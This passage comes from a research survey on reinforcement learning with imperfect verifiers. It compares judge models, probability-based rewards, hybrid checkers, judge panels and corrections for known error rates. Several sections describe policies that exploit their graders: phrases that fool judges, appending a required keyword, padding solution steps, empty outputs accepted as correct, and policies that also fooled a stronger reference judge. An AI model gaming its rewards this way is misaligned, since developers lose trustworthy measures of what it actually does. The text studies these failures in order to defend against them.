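Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, train a language model to judge responses without a written rubric, using tasks where an answer key shows which responses are right. The trained judge then compares several of the policy's responses to the same prompt, writes out its reasoning and scores them relative to one another. These scores serve as the reward. The researchers see rubrics as a special case of this approach, since a judge that reasons can work out suitable criteria itself.

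They report that, in mathematics, physics and instruction following, this beat rule-based answer checks and reward models that only output a score. A judge trained on the policy's own responses did better than one trained on other models' responses, and better than GPT-OSS-120B given only instructions. That makes sense if the policy makes mistakes that other models don't.

Training the judge still uses answer keys. Whether that training carries over to prompts without a key depends on how similar good judgement is in the two cases. A comparison also shows only which response is better, so if every response contains the same error, one of them still gets the highest reward.

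### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Another approach removes the judge altogether. In VeriFree, a method from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the policy writes its reasoning z for a question x. The software then inserts the reference answer y* where the policy's own answer would go, and the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to it:

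$$r = \pi(y^{*} \mid x, z)$$

If only one string of text counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average reward that an exact answer check would give after the same reasoning. Suppose the policy writes the right answer 30% of the time after a given piece of reasoning. The check gives a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. VeriFree's training signal therefore has the same average but less noise.

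The equality no longer holds when an answer has several correct forms. If the reference is 8/5 and the policy would write 1.6, the reward is low even though the reasoning is right. Long answers make this worse, and Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens (words or parts of words). On MMLU-Pro, their method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a specially built model verifier raised it to 65.9%. With two smaller models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. The method's main advantage is that developers no longer have to build, run and defend a verifier.

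*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward less sensitive to wording by using the average probability of an answer's tokens instead of the probability of the whole answer. The latter is the product of the token probabilities, so one unexpected word can make it very small. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, lowering the first to 0.01 cuts the product from 0.032 to 0.006 but the average only from 0.55 to 0.54. RLPR also subtracts the average that the policy would assign without reasoning, so that easily guessed answers get little reward, and sets negative results to zero.

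A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RLPR averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks. Training with rule-based answer checks gave 52.6%, a published model trained with a model verifier scored 52.0%, and VeriFree, which the RLPR team ran themselves, gave 49.4%. The one-point lead over rule-based checks is modest, but the RLPR model had trained on no mathematics problems, and the answers to its training questions are often in words, which rules handle badly.

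Both methods replace the verifier but still need an answer key. They therefore suit questions with a short known answer that the original verifier can't easily check, and are little help with an essay or a new theorem. Like other outcome rewards, they can reward faulty reasoning.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

If skills carried over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, developers could train on the checkable tasks and would not need to verify open-ended answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer in both directions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on sets of 5,000 prompts, varying only the prompts and the reward. The prompts were mathematics problems or open-ended chat requests, among others. The reward came either from an answer check or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and scored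 responses without a reference answer.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

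Training on chat improved scores in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hard AIME problems. Training on mathematics also improved chat scores, but by much less. Adding more checkable subjects didn't close the gap. A published model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, from many fields, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

A base model may already have much of the ability these benchmarks measure, and nearly any sensible reward may bring it out, so the results don't necessarily show that open-ended training teaches general reasoning. Every run raised the mathematics and code scores by similar amounts, even though the mathematics prompts contained hardly any code. The mathematics gains came mostly from the first 1,000 prompts, whereas the chat gains kept growing with more.

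A weakness of the chat scores is that the policy was trained on something close to the test. Its reward model was trained on human preferences, and both chat benchmarks use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. The advantage remained on Arena-Hard, at 77.0% against 62.8%, when Yin and colleagues controlled for length and formatting. But neither benchmark tests factual accuracy as a physician's review would, and on Mahmoud's medical questions, responses became more complete but less accurate.

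Mixing the two kinds of training looks like a reasonable compromise. When half of the prompts were mathematics problems scored by an answer check and half were chat requests scored by the reward model, the policy reached 81.0% on MATH and 76.3% on Arena-Hard, though its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 46.5%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, likewise describes a study in which combining answer checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

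## What does verification engineering do, and how much does it help?

Verification engineering means designing, combining, testing and maintaining verifiers as components with measured error rates. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to instruction following, where a user's request sets conditions on the response.

### Code for counting, a model for judgement

The VerIF method divides constraints into two kinds. Hard constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword, can be checked with simple code, so a language model writes a short Python function for each one before training. Soft constraints, such as tone, require an assessment of the text, so the reasoning model QwQ-32B checks during training whether each response meets all of them.

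Suppose the instruction is "Explain cloud storage to a new colleague in a conversational tone, in no more than 800 words, and mention 'open-source'". The length check is `len(response.split()) <= 800`, and the keyword check searches for "open-source". A 640-word response that contains the keyword but reads like a manual gets 1 from the code and 0 from the model, and the reward is the average, 0.5. A conversational response of 810 words also gets 0.5, with or without the keyword, because the code gives 1 only if both checks pass. The keyword check accepts "open-source" anywhere in the response, so a policy could just add it at the end.

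Peng and colleagues first tested several verifiers on pairs of responses in which one response followed the instruction better. The table shows how often each verifier picked the better one.

| Verifier | Worse response breaks a hard constraint | Worse response breaks a soft constraint | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

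Guessing would score 50%, so ties presumably count as errors. Code that can't assess tone will usually give both responses the same result. Even the combination failed to pick the better response in about four out of ten pairs.

It still worked well as a reward. The researchers used it to train a version of Tulu 3 from before that model's own reinforcement learning, on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. The model's score on IFEval, which tests constraints that code can check, rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. The finished Tulu 3, which had much more training, scores 79.7%. The researchers chose their best checkpoint by its IFEval score, which slightly inflates that result. But the model also improved from 63% to 72% on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints.

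Most of the benefit seems to come from having a good judge. When QwQ-32B checked every constraint without help from code, the trained model reached 81.7% on IFEval and 70% on CFBench. With code alone, it reached 74.7% and 59%. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, lowered the IFEval score to 76.9%. A run that ignored the hard constraints scored 73% on CFBench, a point above the full method, although the paper concludes that removing any component hurts performance.

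Computing rewards with the judge, QwQ-32B, also took about 80% of each training step, even with eight GPUs reserved for it. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts needed only one GPU, and the policy trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a judge model can be biased or open to attack. They usually found their best checkpoint within 200 steps, so their results are weak evidence about what a policy would learn to exploit in a longer run. Huang's policy didn't start fooling its verifier until about step 450.

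### Asking another verifier only when needed

In mathematics, rule checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were correct. The researchers counted a response as correct only if two other language models both accepted it. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of a wrong rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and different notation, such as an inequality where the reference has an interval.

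These rejections do extra damage in GRPO, because a group with no accepted answer gives no training signal. Early in one run, the rule checker accepted no answer in 50% of groups, compared with 35% for the language models.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that judges only the answers the rules reject, as in Huang's hybrid. It adds 6% to training time. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

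Nearly all of the first gain came from the researchers' own benchmark of hard-to-verify answers, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The researchers had also chosen training questions on which the rule checker was known to make mistakes. But the rule checker graded the other three benchmarks, so it may have missed some right answers in unusual forms. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported TinyV's own false-positive rate.

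*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a process reward model when every sampled answer to a problem fails. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, the probability that all eight answers in a group are wrong is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Before training, the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter policy got no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems.

VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO whenever the answer check accepts some solutions in a group and rejects others. When the check rejects all of them, the PRM scores each step, and VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores in that solution. A step's advantage is this sum minus the group's average sum, divided by the standard deviation of the sums. Suppose the PRM scores the steps of two failed solutions 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The sums are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2 for the first solution and 1.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second,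 with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.65. Both opening steps scored 0.9, but their advantages are +1.77 and +0.54 because the later steps scored higher in the first solution.

When the small policy trained on the PRM's scores alone, it collapsed to 31% on GSM8K. With the gate, which uses those scores only when every answer fails the check, it reached 71%, the same as with the answer check alone. A 7-billion-parameter policy didn't collapse even without the gate.

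The paper reports improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two policies, but these are averages of relative changes, which low starting scores inflate. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the small policy and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. With the small policy, adding the gate to the simpler PRM reward gave 26.7%, so the more elaborate step scoring contributed the smaller part of the gain.

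The researchers also prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums for a problem leaves the advantages unchanged, and they argue that this makes the PRM harder to exploit. But the proof doesn't cover a phrase that adds 0.1 to every step's score, because the sums wouldn't shift uniformly. In a three-step solution, the first sum would rise by 0.3 and the last by 0.1. Longer solutions also accumulate larger sums, so padding a solution with extra steps might increase its reward.

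### Why nine judges are worth about two

Another remedy is to let several judges vote. If nine judges were each right 68% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right far more often than any one of them. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found that they tend to be wrong about the same items.

If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges carries about as much information as

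$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent ones. The measured φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Adding similar judges forever would bring the total only to 1/0.391, or 2.6.

The nine judges' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer would need labelled data to know which judge was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

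Using judges from different companies helped little, since errors were almost as correlated across model families as within them. Asking the judges to reason before answering made the correlation slightly stronger. Excluding one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a method that models the judges' shared biases beat majority voting on most benchmarks, so the best way to combine votes is still disputed.

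Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the datasets include sentences that people disagree about. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a set of paired responses with fixed answers. Kohli didn't report results for mathematical reasoning separately or use a panel as a training reward. Combining Kong's eight proof reviewers helped far less than it would have if they were independent, which suggests that proof checking has the same problem.

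### Correcting the update for known error rates

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can leave the verifier alone and adjust the reward. Let r be the verifier's reward and r* the reward that an accurate verifier would give. Wrong outputs earn α on average and correct ones 1 − β, so

$$E[r \mid r^{*}] = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,r^{*}$$

Subtracting α and dividing by 1 − α − β gives a corrected reward whose average is r*:

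$$\hat r = \frac{r-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs (α = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (β = 0.2), an accepted output gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 9/7 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −1/7. Correct outputs then average 0.8 × 9/7 − 0.2 × 1/7 = 1, and wrong outputs average 0.1 × 9/7 − 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this correction and discuss several ways it can fail:

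- When J, the denominator, is small, the corrected rewards become extreme. With α = β = 0.45, they are 5.5 and −4.5, so each mistaken verdict has a large effect.
- The rates may be wrong. If α is really 0.3 in the example, wrong outputs average 2/7 instead of 0.
- Errors may depend on what the output contains. A phrase that the verifier always accepts earns 9/7 every time, which is more than correct outputs earn on average.
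- GRPO's own formula cancels the correction. If the verifier accepts two solutions out of eight, their advantage is +1.73 with or without it, because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

Cai and colleagues therefore skip GRPO's normalisation and use the corrected value directly as the advantage. They also propose a version that needs only β, which gives accepted outputs a weight of β and rejected ones β − 1 (here 0.2 and −0.8). Correct outputs then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.7, so training works mainly by making wrong outputs less likely.

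Developers can estimate β during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a model such as TinyV. Suppose the rules accept 500 answers and reject 500, and TinyV overturns 6 of a sample of 50 rejections. That implies about 60 of the 500 rejected answers were correct. If all 500 accepted answers were also correct, β is about 60/560, or 0.11.

The theory doesn't fully explain why either correction should help. Both shift the reward by a constant, and the full correction also rescales it, but neither operation changes the average direction of a basic policy update. With random errors, that direction is already right without correction as long as J is positive, as in Rad's analysis. Some of the benefit may come from dropping the normalisation, which also lets a group with no accepted answers affect training.

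In one experiment, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered a small Qwen model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. With a real rule-based checker, the correction that needs only β beat ordinary training by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models.

In the same comparison, adding TinyV's verdicts without correction beat the plain rule checker with only one of the four models. This is probably because Cai and colleagues trained the models on a collection whose answers Xu and colleagues describe as easy to verify. TinyV therefore had fewer wrong rejections to overturn, and its own false positives may have cancelled the benefit. A second verifier is thus worth adding only where the first rejects many correct answers.

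The correction also depends on errors being roughly random. Gupta and Joshi report that the β-only version failed, even with the true error rates, in Zhu and Kang's experiments, where wrong reference answers followed the model's own mistakes. Nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

### Repairing labels and tests

In those experiments, only fixing the reference answers worked. Faulty reference answers and labels are common, even in widely used datasets. According to Gupta and Joshi, studies have found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K.

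Checking every label or test takes a lot of work, so it helps to know where to look. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested a low-effort way to find weak test suites in MBPP, whose programming tasks have about three tests each. Before training, an untrained model writes 16 programs per task, and the audit counts those that pass the original tests but fail a much larger suite of about 105 tests per task. The counts predicted well which tasks would reward programs that the larger suite rejects during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of these rewards.

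Zhang then trained two sets of policies on the same 250 tasks, one rewarded by the original tests and the other by the larger suite. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. Yet on new tasks, the policies trained with the larger suite did only 0.2 points better, and the 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points.

One reason may be errors in the larger suite, since only 48% of the 2,821 rewarded programs it rejected were actually wrong. The policies were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted 400 steps. A larger policy might exploit more flaws in the tests. At this scale, repairing the tests mainly made the training reward a more reliable measure of progress.

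Repairs need checking too, since most of the extra tests Rajan's model wrote rejected the reference fix. A repair loop that ran its changes in an isolated environment before accepting them did better, fixing 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60 in total.

Formal tools can supply more accurate step labels from the start, whereas PRISM changed how a PRM learns from its labels and DeepSeekMath-V2 added a model to check the verifier's objections. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) describes FoVer, in which a language model writes solutions to logic and theorem-proving tasks. Z3, which tests whether logical constraints can all hold at once, or Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, then labels each step. The mistakes in these solutions are the model's own, unlike the errors that Chi and Wang planted.

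PRMs trained on FoVer's labels reportedly also improved at checking ordinary mathematics and general reasoning. Rahman and Alsharari try to explain this with an upper bound on the PRM's error in new subjects. But the bound grows with the difference between the training steps and the new ones, and formal logic is so unlike ordinary prose that the bound probably guarantees nothing. So far, the evidence for transfer comes from experiments, and Chi and Wang's PRMs transferred only weakly to mathematics.

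Where accurate checking is possible but expensive, developers can use it occasionally. This helped in Egashira's experiments with planted triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe similar results for policies trained with the majority answer among their own samples in place of reference answers. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Checking the majority answer with a Lean proof gave almost the same average score as training with reference answers (35.4 versus 35.6). Obtaining reference answers for 20% of the problems also prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems deliberately instead of at random.

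### Comparing the remedies

The next table follows Gupta and Joshi's comparison and adds gains from the individual studies. These gains come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Errors it was tested on | Reported gain | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the update | Random errors, format-dependent errors, real rule checkers | 1.4 to 2.4 points with a real checker | Needs error rates, fails on wrong references that match the model's mistakes |
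| Ask a model about rejected answers | Right answers that rules reject | 2.3 to 2.8 points | 6% to 26% more training time, may add false positives |
| Use a PRM only when all answers fail | Exploitation of the PRM | 1.6 to 3.0 points | Needs a PRM, leaves the answer checker's errors in place |
| Retrain a judge on phrases that fool it | Phrases that a policy or a search discovered | Prevented all eight collapses | One policy and judge, new phrases still work |
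| Correct reference answers | Wrong references | 8.5 to 10 points when all were wrong | Covers only what someone audits |
| Strengthen test suites | Weak tests | 0.2 points | New tests can reject working programs |
| Harden the software around an agent | Exploits of the grading program | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% | Separate work for each environment, mostly untested in training |
| Use an accurate verifier at some steps | Planted triggers | Prevents plateau or collapse | Needed at 10% to 50% of steps, the trigger persists |
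| Combine several judges | Shared errors among judges | At most 11% of the gap to independent voting in one study | More judge calls, untested in training |

Targeted retraining reduced the judge's false positives but did not eliminate them. The judge had accepted empty outputs and certain meaningless phrases. Fine-tuning it on the phrases that a search had found cut its average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42. A new search still found phrases that the retrained judge accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

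A more accurate verifier doesn't necessarily train a much better policy. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but it improved a trained policy by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No single remedy has been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together, so developers will probably have to combine several. The combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

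### What to measure and report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol to make such studies comparable. Its most important item is to measure α and β on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, because a test set of other models' answers can't reveal a phrase that only this policy has learned to write.

The sample has to include both accepted and rejected outputs, unlike the samples in the audits by Xu and colleagues and by Rajan. It may need to grow as the policy improves. If a policy solves half of its problems, 400 outputs contain about 200 wrong ones, enough for a reasonable estimate of α. If it later solves 95%, the same number of outputs contains only about 20 wrong ones. Three false positives among those 20 would give an α estimate of 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.38.

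The protocol also asks researchers to

- name the verifier's version and settings, and the grader used for the final evaluation;
- attack model verifiers deliberately, for example with blank or meaningless responses;
- plot a trusted measure of correctness beside the training reward;
- report the final checkpoint as well as the best one, and the variation between runs;
- test more than one family of models, on benchmarks newer than those models;
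- compare the result with training on random rewards and on rewards for format alone.

The results of several studies would look different under these rules. Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide a later collapse. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH score by 21 points, more than most of the remedies in the table did.

When there is no answer key, the trusted measure is the hardest item to supply because it usually has to be another model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge that served as the standard. One policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark this way.
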